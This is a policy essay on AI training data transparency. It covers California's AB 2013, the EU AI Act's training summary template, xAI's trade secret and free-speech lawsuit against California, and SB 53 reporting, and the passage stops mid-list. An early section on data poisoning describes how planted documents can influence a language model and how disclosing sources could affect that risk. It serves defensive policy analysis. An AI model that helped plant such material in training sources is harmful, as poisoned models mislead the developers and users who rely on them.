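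OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America. Each flag would then be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct (1 ÷ 0.52). In the invented example, the number of flags would fall from 1,090 to 567 and precision would rise from 8% to 16%. That would spare reviewers a lot of unnecessary work, but most flags would still be wrong. Readers can't tell from the relative improvement alone whether precision rose from 8% to 16% or from 40% to 77%.

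Early results from other companies are equally hard to compare. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, but that figure leaves out less certain flags. According to invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but a company may have reasons not to ban someone even when a flag is correct.

### Whether naming data sources invites tampering

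Developers could also worry that information about training data will help attackers. An attacker who knows where a developer collects its data might plant harmful material there to influence a future model, which is called data poisoning. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 planted documents could affect models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, this was roughly 0.00016% of the training text.

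The researchers added the documents to the training data themselves, so the study doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to get them collected by a developer and past its filters. It does suggest that an attacker would not need to control a large source, so a report that gave each source's share of the training data would add little to the risk. The risk depends more on whether outsiders can add material to a source and whether the developer will collect from it again.

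Timing also limits the danger, because a transparency report describes data that the developer has already collected. Attackers cannot use the report to tamper with the model it covers. They could use it against a later model only if the developer returns to the same source.

Disclosing broad categories of training data carries almost no risk of this kind. OpenAI's usual list of source types includes no specific source where an attacker could plant material. A more detailed list, such as news, computer code and scientific papers, would add little risk, since attackers would already assume that a general-purpose model had learned from all of them.

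Developers can also safely name some data sources. For example, OpenAI named NCMEC as its partner for the child-safety classifier, and the public can't edit NCMEC's archive of past cases. The same is often true of licensed book collections and datasets whose publishers no longer change them. Naming a source is riskiest when it is small, anyone can edit it, and the developer regularly collects from it. A developer could describe such sources as a group, or name them after it has stopped using them.

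Naming a source can also help defenders. Suppose the managers of a public archive discover that someone planted 300 documents in it last spring. If developers had named the archive and given the dates they collected data from it, businesses could work out which models might be affected. If every developer had written only "publicly available data", the archive's managers wouldn't know whom to warn, and customers would have to wait for the developers to investigate.

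Filtering is also a safeguard, so developers can treat it the same way as the biology filter. They can disclose that they remove duplicates and screen sources for tampering, and they can report how well the screening worked in tests. They have better reason to withhold the exact rules and any planted material that got through. They can still describe the main kinds of data they use and name sources that outsiders can't change.

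## What training data summaries contain and whom they serve

A training data summary publicly describes the sources and kinds of data used to train a model, without releasing the data itself. Two laws now require one. California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the EU began enforcing Article 53(1)(d) of its AI Act on August 2. Developers have since posted dozens of summaries, but the largest companies still disclose little more than categories of data.

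### Seven levels of detail

Suppose a developer has built an image generator. It could describe the training data at any of these levels:

| Level | What the developer might publish |
|---|---|
| Broad categories | "Public web images, licensed images and synthetic images" |
| Named datasets | The name and version of each image collection |
| Leading web domains | The sites that supplied the most images |
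| Proportions | "30% stock photographs, 12% illustrations" |
| Processing recipe | The rules for removing, rewriting and repeating items |
| List of works | The title, creator or web address of every image |
| The data itself | The images and their captions |

The levels run roughly from least to most revealing, but the order depends on the reader. A rival would learn a lot from the proportions and the recipe, but they would be almost useless to an illustrator looking for her own work, who needs the names of sites and works. A developer can therefore give rights holders much of what they want without publishing its recipe.

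### What California asks for

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, it covers releases since January 2022, including free ones, and has no general exemption for small companies or open models. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists 12 topics, which fall into four groups:

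- **Origin:** the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data
- **Content:** the number of data points, their types, and how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- **Rights and people:** whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate information about consumers
- **Handling and timing:** any cleaning or processing, when the developer collected the data, and when it first used them

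The legislature didn't define "high-level". It also included no penalty in the law, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. The phrase "sources or owners of the datasets" could mean the names of datasets, which is the second level. OpenAI and Anthropic both took it to mean categories, and Goodwin expects other developers to copy them. (xAI is challenging the law in court.)

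OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs covering all the company's systems together. OpenAI gives the size as "trillions of tokens" and says that the data include both material that may be under copyright and material in the public domain, as almost any large collection of text would. Anthropic's disclosure is longer and goes through the topics one by one. Anthropic says that personal information appears in its web data "incidentally". Neither company names a dataset in its disclosure.

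### What the EU template asks for

The EU asks for more. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a form that every provider of a general-purpose model must complete, including providers of open models. The first section covers the provider, the model, and the size and general character of the data. The second covers the data's sources, and the third covers how the provider respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content.

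The Commission had to take account of trade secrets, so it asks for different amounts of detail about different sources:

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licenses, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
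| Scraped websites | The crawlers, their behavior, the dates, the types of site and a list of leading domains |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated the data |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data that the provider used in any one medium, such as text or images. The provider must list the 10% of scraped domains from which it took the most content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

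The domain rule could reveal quite a lot. Suppose a developer scraped 1,000,000 domains, and the second-largest supplied half as much content as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. The top 100,000 domains would then account for this share of the content:

(ln 100,000 + 0.577) ÷ (ln 1,000,000 + 0.577) = 12.09 ÷ 14.39 ≈ 84%

Even a small company's list of 1,000 names would cover about 52%. But the large developer's list would omit 900,000 sites, most of them small. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a domain that isn't on the list.

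On the seven-level scale, the EU therefore requires the third level for scraped sites, the second for large public datasets and only the first for licensed data. It doesn't require proportions, detailed recipes or lists of works. Providers report size only by ticking one of three bands. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* found that models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta shared the top band for text with SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters.

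The obligation has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The EU has since amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, which postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began on schedule on August 2, 2026.

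The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information on August 24. The office can check whether a provider has completed the form properly, but it won't check whether a model's training data include a particular work.

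### What developers have posted

In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four documents that developers had labeled as EU summaries, none from a leading US laboratory. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website from the AI Accountability Lab that grew out of the paper, now lists 80. It also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't seem to have one. Six are from IBM and Writer, the two companies with the highest scores in the 2025 transparency index. The lab calls this list preliminary, and some of the missing summaries may exist, since summaries are hard to find.

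The lab grades each summary for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether readers can find, understand and act on it). The table includes Bielik, a Polish model from the open collaboration SpeakLeash, and Apertus, a Swiss public project.

| Model | What the developer discloses about its sources | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | One named public dataset, and types of website | C+ | D+ |
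| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | No list of scraped domains | C | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | X, but no named public dataset | C | C |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | Public datasets, partly by pointing to other papers | B+ | C+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | Public datasets only, with no crawler of its own | A | A+ |

OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages from which it took text. It also ticked the boxes for public image, audio and video datasets, but named none. Under the 3% rule, that would be correct only if it used at least 34 public datasets in each of these media, because 33 datasets of 3% each add up to only 99%. This is possible but would be surprising. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from the company formerly called xAI, names no public dataset in any medium. The AI Office could check whether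 the companies followed the rule by asking each one how many datasets it used and how large the biggest was.

Neither company provides the list of domains that the template asks for. OpenAI instead describes types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". SpacexAI does much the same and names only X, its own platform. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl but not which version, so readers couldn't look up which pages it contained.

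OpenAI's two disclosures are also hard to reconcile. In its California disclosure, the company says it began collecting data in about 2018. In its EU summary, it dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. The earlier date may refer to pages somebody else had saved, but OpenAI doesn't explain it.

The grades help compare how well developers completed the form, but a high grade doesn't always mean the public learned much. Bria, a developer of image models, gets a B+ and an A+ for Bria 3.2, which uses only licensed images. The template calls for very little information about licensed data, so Bria could get high grades without naming its licensors. Open projects such as Apertus also have an easier task, because they can name public datasets without breaking a contract or revealing a private collection.

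### Can an illustrator find out whether a developer used her drawing?

Suppose an illustrator has posted a drawing on her website and on X, and she wants to know which developers trained a model on it.

She learns from OpenAI's EU summary that GPT-6 Astra's training data include more than a billion images of "natural scenes, objects, people, and diagrams". Illustrations aren't on that list, though it doesn't rule them out. She also learns that OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot, so she can check her website's logs for its visits and block future ones. A logged visit would show that OpenAI could have copied the drawing, but not that the drawing remained in the training data after filtering.

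SpacexAI tells her more. It says that Grok 4.5's training images include "certain visual art works" and images from X, and that it doesn't train on X data from users who have opted out. If she never opted out, the company may well have used her drawing, but "certain" is too vague to confirm it. For Anthropic, she can again check only her own visitor logs.

Image generators matter more to her because they may compete with her for work. Midjourney says in its *AB2013 Documentation* that it chooses data that help its models learn "artistic styles", and that the data include content crawled from the public web. Her drawing fits that description, but so do billions of other pictures. The *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) from Black Forest Labs, a German developer, is no more specific. It lists categories such as private data from third parties, usage data and synthetic data.

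Bria comes closest to giving her an answer. If it used only licensed images, and neither she nor an agency representing her licensed the drawing, the drawing should not be in its training data. She still has to trust the company, and an agency may have licensed her work without her noticing.

None of these developers gives her a definite yes. She needs a search tool that compares her drawing with the training images and reports close matches. A developer could offer one without publishing a list of the works it used, provided that it kept suitable records. A complete list of domains wouldn't give her an answer, because a site can host millions of images and a developer may use only some of them. Even a list of works might not help if somebody had reposted the drawing under another file name. Writers are better off when a developer names a public dataset, since they can download it and search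 for their own sentences.

### What each reader could do with more detail

Besides seeking licenses or suing, rights holders could use the names of sites and datasets to check whether developers respect their opt-outs. EU law generally allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has opted out, but an opt-out does little if nobody can tell when a developer ignores it. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that this argument was one reason the EU added the summary to the AI Act. According to Maynard, a coalition of 38 creator and rights holder organizations says the EU's rules still don't give them enough information to exercise their rights.

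People whose personal data a developer collected have a similar problem. Researchers at two Los Angeles universities sent requests for personal data to businesses including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed the request about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. If a developer named a patient forum and gave the dates when it collected posts, former members could work out whether it might have their posts, including ones they later deleted, and send a precise request. The wording in OpenAI's California document, "may include personal information", is too vague to help them do this.

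Business customers want to know about legal risk and whether a model suits their users. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) argue in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that companies using AI to screen job applicants can't assess their risk of being sued without some information about the training data. A customer may not need a list of works for this and would learn more from knowing which data the developer licensed, which countries and languages the data cover, and whether the developer will pay if a rights holder sues.

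Researchers studying bias would gain most from proportions, which neither law requires. OpenAI says its data have "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". If the text came to 10 trillion tokens, Estonian could make up 0.01% of it (1 billion tokens) or 0.1% (10 billion). OpenAI's wording fits both, although the difference might matter a great deal to Estonian users. SpeakLeash is more informative about Bielik, mentioning Polish and EU legal texts and the Wikipedias in two regional languages, Silesian and Kashubian.

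Researchers can find some problems only by examining the data itself. Whitmer and Rashkovich point to the discovery of child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. Outsiders found the material because the dataset was open, and a summary like those OpenAI and Anthropic have posted would not have led them to it.

### How disclosure exposes developers to lawsuits

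Developers have a reason to be vague, since a named source can become evidence in a lawsuit. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors that covered about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,000 per book. US law allows statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts reserved for willful infringement. For the same number of books, that would be $360 million to $72 billion.

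Anthropic had publicly acknowledged using the Pile, an open collection of text. The Pile's creators had documented that it included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Writers relied on both disclosures when they sued Anthropic in 2024. Pretrial discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records, then revealed that Anthropic had downloaded millions more books from pirate libraries. The judge ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The class he certified, and therefore the later settlement, covered the pirate libraries but not Books3.

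Public disclosure therefore mattered mainly because it gave the authors grounds to sue, and court-ordered disclosure then produced the rest of the evidence. A training data summary might not have revealed the pirate libraries. A developer could describe them as "publicly available data", and the EU template covers only content used in training, while Anthropic's problem was partly that it had kept copies, whether or not it trained on them. Still, a developer could reasonably conclude from this case that naming datasets is dangerous. The same applies to privacy, because a developer that names a patient forum also tells the forum's members and the data protection authorities where to look.

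Critics can reply that avoiding liability is a private reason for secrecy, and that the public has no interest in helping a company escape valid claims. This is largely right, and it is close to what EU law states. Under the AI Act, the summary should help copyright holders and others "exercise and enforce their rights", so a developer can't sensibly object that it might do so.

Developers have two better answers. First, much of the law is unsettled, so even a company that acted lawfully may spend years in court. That is a real burden, but courts can dismiss weak claims, and a detailed summary can also prevent lawsuits by showing that a developer never used a source. Second, voluntary disclosure puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because rights holders will sue the company that names its sources and overlook the one that doesn't. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary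 disclosure, but it also supports requiring every developer to disclose the same facts. The EU formally has such a rule, but it can't solve the problem while the large developers leave out their domain lists.

### Protecting the people in the data

Protecting privacy is a better reason to withhold detail, because it benefits people other than the developer. A list of works could include the web address of a pseudonymous post about an illness, or the file name of a photograph that contains a child's full name. Such material might have been almost impossible to find before the developer published the list. Publishing the data itself would be worse, since people could no longer remove the material by deleting the original.

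LAION-5B, the image dataset that contained abuse material, consists of links and captions, so it is effectively a list of works. The list allowed researchers to find and report illegal images, but it could also have led offenders to them. Few people would want developers to publish such links for the sake of transparency.

This reason is strongest for individual addresses and for small sites where the name alone is sensitive, such as a support group for people with a rare disease. It doesn't justify withholding the name of a newspaper, a stock-image agency or a social network with millions of users, because the name reveals nothing about any individual. One way to tell the two reasons apart is to ask whether the person in the data would want the developer to keep the detail secret. The patient probably would, but the illustrator wants it disclosed.

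The EU's domain rule happens to protect the patient fairly well, since small sites rarely reach the top 10%. For the same reason, it fails an illustrator whose work appears only on her own small site. Developers could serve both by answering them privately. The illustrator could prove that she controls her website, for instance by adding a code to it, and the developer could then tell her what it took from the site. The patient could find out the same about her posts by proving that the account is hers. The Commission's request procedure is a step in this direction, but it is voluntary for developers and covers only protected works, not personal data.

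## Whether training data sources are trade secrets

Developers also describe their data sources vaguely to stop competitors from copying them. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not publicly known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. xAI (now SpaceXAI) argues in court that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets are trade secrets, and that California's AB 2013 would destroy its property by making the company publish them.

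### What a rival could do with the information

xAI describes the harm from disclosure in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It says that developers spend heavily on finding good data that their competitors don't have. For example, a developer might train a legal model on material from Justia, a legal information site, or the Government Publishing Office, as well as the court websites that everybody uses. A rival that learned of a source it was missing would immediately try to get it. xAI also says that disclosing a dataset's size would help rivals find gaps in their own collections, and that disclosing its cleaning methods would show which data it thinks are most useful.

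Justia and the Government Publishing Office are weak examples, because anyone building a legal model would soon find them. The argument is stronger for obscure sources. Suppose a developer spends $10 million testing 100 archives, at $100,000 each, and finds that four improve its model. A rival that tested the same archives in random order would need an average of about 40 tests (2 × 101 ÷ 5), or about $4 million, to find two of the four. If the developer published the names of two, the rival could test those for $200,000.

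A short list of unusual suppliers could reveal more than the long list of domains that the EU template calls for. If the same two names appeared among 50,000 websites, the rival could rule out the sites it already used, but it might still have thousands to test.

Rivals can also identify data sources in other ways. They can guess the popular websites, read about many licensing deals in the press, and ask suppliers directly. A supplier without an exclusive contract has good reason to sell them the same archive. Rivals can't easily use these methods to learn the proportions of a training mix or the exact filtering rules.

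Rivals can also hire people who know a developer's data sources. xAI sued OpenAI over hiring its staff, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for a second time in June. She found that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. xAI has appealed. Engineers who change jobs still owe their old employer confidentiality, so staff moves spread general know-how more freely than specific facts. These moves make secrecy less valuable in practice, but a developer doesn't lose its legal protection just because a rival could hire its staff.

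There is little evidence, at least in this case, of how much disclosure would cost. xAI relies on two declarations about how rivals would react to argue economic harm, and gives no estimate of the loss. IBM's openness about its data is weak evidence because IBM serves a different market. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries under AB 2013 without suing, but they disclosed too little to show what naming sources would cost. A better test would be whether rivals license or crawl the sources that developers name sooner than similar unnamed ones.

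Disclosure could hurt xAI without hurting the public. The Open Markets Institute, which supports California in the case, argues that basic disclosures about training data can help identify market concentration. Smaller developers might also catch up faster if they knew which data were worth buying. But developers would have less reason to pay for a $10 million search if everyone could copy the results.

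### Applying the legal test to each detail

California and federal law define trade secrets in much the same way. Federal law adds that others must not be able to obtain the information easily by proper means. xAI can probably meet the secrecy requirement for whatever it hasn't published. It says that employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need, for only as long as a project requires. The harder question is whether each detail has value because rivals don't know it:

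| Detail | What AB 2013 requires | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Use of public web pages | A general description | Not a secret, since everybody assumes it |
| Name of a popular website | Unclear | Very unlikely to be a secret |
| Name of an obscure source | Unclear | Possibly a secret, if rivals don't know its value |
| Name of a licensed supplier | Unclear, but the developer must say whether it bought or licensed data | Not a secret once either side announces the deal |
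| Price and terms of a license | Not listed | Often a secret |
| Size of the data | The number of data points, with ranges allowed for changing datasets | Weak for a broad range, stronger for an exact figure |
| Proportions of the mix | Not listed | Probably a secret |
| Filtering | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why | The exact rules may be secret, but not the fact of filtering |

The law doesn't clearly require most of the details with the strongest claim to protection, such as proportions and exact filtering rules. Hattingh (2026) similarly argues in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that if xAI has invented a better way to filter data, it can say that it filters its data without revealing how. Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for anything as general as OpenAI's or Anthropic's summary to contain a trade secret.

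xAI has two reasonable answers. One is that a new combination of public sources can be a trade secret even when every source in it is well known, as a federal court in California said in 2006. A list of famous websites might therefore reveal something valuable if it showed how a developer combined them. But a list without proportions reveals much less about the combination. The other is that AB 2013 requires developers to describe how their datasets further the system's purpose, and xAI can't tell whether this means its internal views on the value of each dataset. A state official who read the requirement that way could demand real secrets.

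xAI also points out that judges in copyright cases have issued orders protecting AI training data. These orders are weaker support than they seem. They cover material that the other side's lawyers want to inspect, which may include the data itself, so they don't show that a public summary would reveal a secret.

Information published in one place is also no longer secret anywhere else. The EU summary for Grok 4.5 names X as a source, so the company can't claim that fact as a trade secret in California. If the EU made developers publish their lists of leading domains, the developers would lose most of their argument for hiding those names from Californians.

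### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be such property. Monsanto had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell pesticides. The law let the agency disclose some of this data and use it when assessing competitors' products.

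The result depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, federal law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. Before 1972 the law contained no such guarantee, and after 1978 it set out how the agency might use and disclose companies' data. Companies that submitted data in either period could not reasonably expect more secrecy than the law offered. Even for the protected years, the Court would not block disclosure, because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation.

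*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is more helpful to xAI. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report each brand's additives in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement as a taking. The court was concerned that the lists would make brands much easier to copy, and wrote that a state destroying valuable trade secrets must show "more than a possible beneficial effect". If Massachusetts had to meet that standard for cigarettes, California can't win simply by pointing to an important public purpose.

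But a ranked list of additives is close to a recipe, while a high-level summary of training data is not. A closer equivalent would be a list of xAI's datasets ranked by their share of the mix, which AB 2013 doesn't clearly require. *Reilly* also comes from the appeals court for New England, so California's federal courts don't have to follow it.

xAI makes two kinds of takings claim. Its bolder claim is that compulsory disclosure is a taking in itself, much like seizing land, because the right to keep others out is the essence of a trade secret. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won with this argument. It fits awkwardly, because the state would destroy the secret without gaining control of it.

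The more conventional claim is a regulatory taking, in which a rule restricts property so severely that the government must pay the owner. Courts weigh the economic harm, the company's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI began developing its models in spring 2023, nine or ten months before a legislator introduced AB 2013 and about a year and a half before the governor signed it. It released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the signing, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 afterwards. Its claim is strongest for the two older models, because the law applies retroactively to releases from January 2022 onward. xAI had notice of the law when it released the newer ones, as Monsanto did after 1978, though it may have reused data collected earlier.

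California can argue that companies accept disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state. It already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. Hattingh adds that AI regulation was so new in 2023 that no developer could reasonably have ruled out disclosure rules. The argument is fairly persuasive, but he admits that it is weaker for models already on the market, because a company can no longer decide not to release them.

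### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company made three claims: that the law took its property, violated its right to free speech and was unconstitutionally vague. The next day it posted a limited summary, which it said revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it during the case.

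PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. He agreed that xAI could sue, since it didn't want to disclose more and the state wouldn't rule out enforcement. He also accepted that datasets could, hypothetically, be trade secrets. But xAI had acknowledged that AI companies' datasets overlap, and it had not claimed that its own were unique or of unusual size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry".

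Courts routinely let companies file details of their trade secrets under seal, so a company can describe a secret to a judge without making it public. xAI could have given the judge the names of a few valuable sources and evidence that its rivals lacked them, and it can still do so if the case continues.

Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage. xAI had argued that the law didn't define "dataset" and that it couldn't tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal noted that xAI used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. The objection about length is more reasonable, but it weakens the takings claim, because xAI can hardly show that the law requires it to disclose a trade secret if nobody knows how much detail the law requires.

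The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on it, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that Bernal didn't rule the law constitutional and decided only that xAI hadn't met the demanding standard for emergency relief.

In May, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse a decision it called "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). According to Popular AI's summary of the later briefs, California replied in July that its AI data disclosure law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hadn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. xAI answered in September that competitors could learn which data to gather even from an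 incomplete list of its sources.

That is xAI's best argument, and the example of the 100 archives shows how it could be true. But it shows only that some partial lists would help rivals. xAI still has to show that it has sources of that kind and that the law would require it to name them. California weakens its own position by saying that the law requires little detail while refusing to promise not to take action against xAI for publishing a general summary. If the state accepted such summaries, most of the trade secret dispute would disappear.

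The court heard oral argument on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by November 28. Bernal has paused the case in his court during the appeal, and the law remains in force.

### How strictly courts should review disclosure laws

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship, but courts give governments more freedom to require the disclosure of commercial facts. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" services to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because the information was factual and uncontroversial and requiring it was reasonably related to preventing deception.

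The parties disagree about which of three tests applies:

| Test | What the state must show | Likely effect on other reporting laws |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | Most ordinary disclosure laws survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary | States need better evidence, and companies have more grounds to sue |
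| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and fits it closely | Many disclosure laws are at risk |

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that AB 2013 makes it say things it would rather not say, and that the exemptions for security, aviation and defense systems favor some speakers over others. It relies partly on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law about social media companies' content rules. It also argues that *Zauderer* covers only misleading advertising and that commercial speech means speech proposing a transaction, which a data summary doesn't do.

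Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, responds that the law in *X Corp.* would have made companies reveal their opinions on politically charged content, while AB 2013 requires facts about a product. The Ninth Circuit had already applied *Zauderer* beyond deceptive advertising in a 2019 case. The nonprofit argues that if a company's reluctance to speak were enough to defeat a disclosure law, drug makers could refuse to list dangerous side effects. It also notes that xAI itself compared training data to ingredients when arguing that the data was a trade secret.

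Comparing training data to ingredients supports California's position on free speech, because courts have long accepted ingredient labels. It also supports xAI's position on trade secrets, because an exact recipe can be a trade secret. These positions are compatible, since a state could require developers to name their data sources but not the proportions, just as a bakery may have to list flour and nuts on its packaging but not the quantities. However, the name of an obscure archive might itself be valuable, unlike the name of a commodity such as flour.

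Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI products, and he rejected xAI's theory that the state was trying to influence what models output. xAI had relied on a phrase about datasets "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but the phrase came from a labor federation's advocacy, not from the law or a legislator. Bernal thought it "strained credulity" to claim that no consumer could use information about training data. He left open whether the law requires more than necessary, and xAI probably has its best chance on that question.

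The choice of test matters beyond California. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which require AI companies to disclose information. Sokhansanj says the same reasoning could apply to financial, environmental and health disclosures. Rulings on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten other laws less. SB 53, for example, lets developers redact trade secrets, which largely answers a takings claim. But redaction doesn't answer the free-speech claim, because the developer must still publish the rest.

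Even a middle position would have drawbacks. Benjamin Rashkovich, a lawyer for the nonprofit that supports California, warns that repeated requests for injunctions could make AI laws stop and start unpredictably. He expects the courts to lean toward California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also favors a relaxed test, but only where the information is accurate and disclosure does not unduly burden speech. That condition matters because a state could misuse disclosure rules to harass a company whose views it disliked. Judge Forrest's question raised the same problem. *Zauderer* partly addresses it by excluding controversial statements, but courts still have to decide which facts about AI are controversial.

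### What a ruling could settle

The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. Its ruling could still settle which free-speech test applies to laws like AB 2013 in the nine western states it covers, and other courts might follow its reasoning. The ruling is less likely to settle whether training data sources are trade secrets, because that depends on facts about particular sources that xAI has not yet provided. If the court finds xAI's claim too vague, another developer could still bring a specific one.

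California could also win without making the summaries more useful. The easiest way to defend AB 2013 is to argue that it requires very little, and a court that accepted this might confirm that five general paragraphs are enough. An illustrator would then be no better able to find out whether her drawing was in the training data.

The legislature could fix this by specifying what developers must disclose, for example the names of their largest sources but not the proportions or filtering rules. If the rule applied only to future models, developers would know about it before they invested in the data. Under *Monsanto*, that notice would make a takings claim much harder to win.

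## What safety reporting laws require and let developers redact

xAI went to court to avoid publishing what it considers trade secrets. SB 53, California's safety reporting law for the most powerful models, gives developers an easier way to protect them. A developer can redact its report, which means removing specific information before publication, if it explains what it removed and why. Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the EU has a voluntary code that also lets developers remove sensitive material.

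### Who has to report, and when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bases a developer's duties on its revenue and the amount of computing it uses to train a model. A frontier developer has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. This total includes later training, so a developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations at first and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning would exceed the threshold. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

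Outsiders often can't tell which companies these are, because few developers publish their training compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can check that a definition applies to a company.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to somebody outside the company, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A model used only by the developer's staff therefore needs no public report, however capable. Large developers must still send the state confidential summaries of the risks from such use. Each large developer explains in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial,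 which gives it some control over how often it reports.

### What the report must contain

Every frontier developer has to publish seven facts, none of which is a safety finding: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The law's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that published nothing would break the law without risking a fine under it.

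Large frontier developers must add summaries of:

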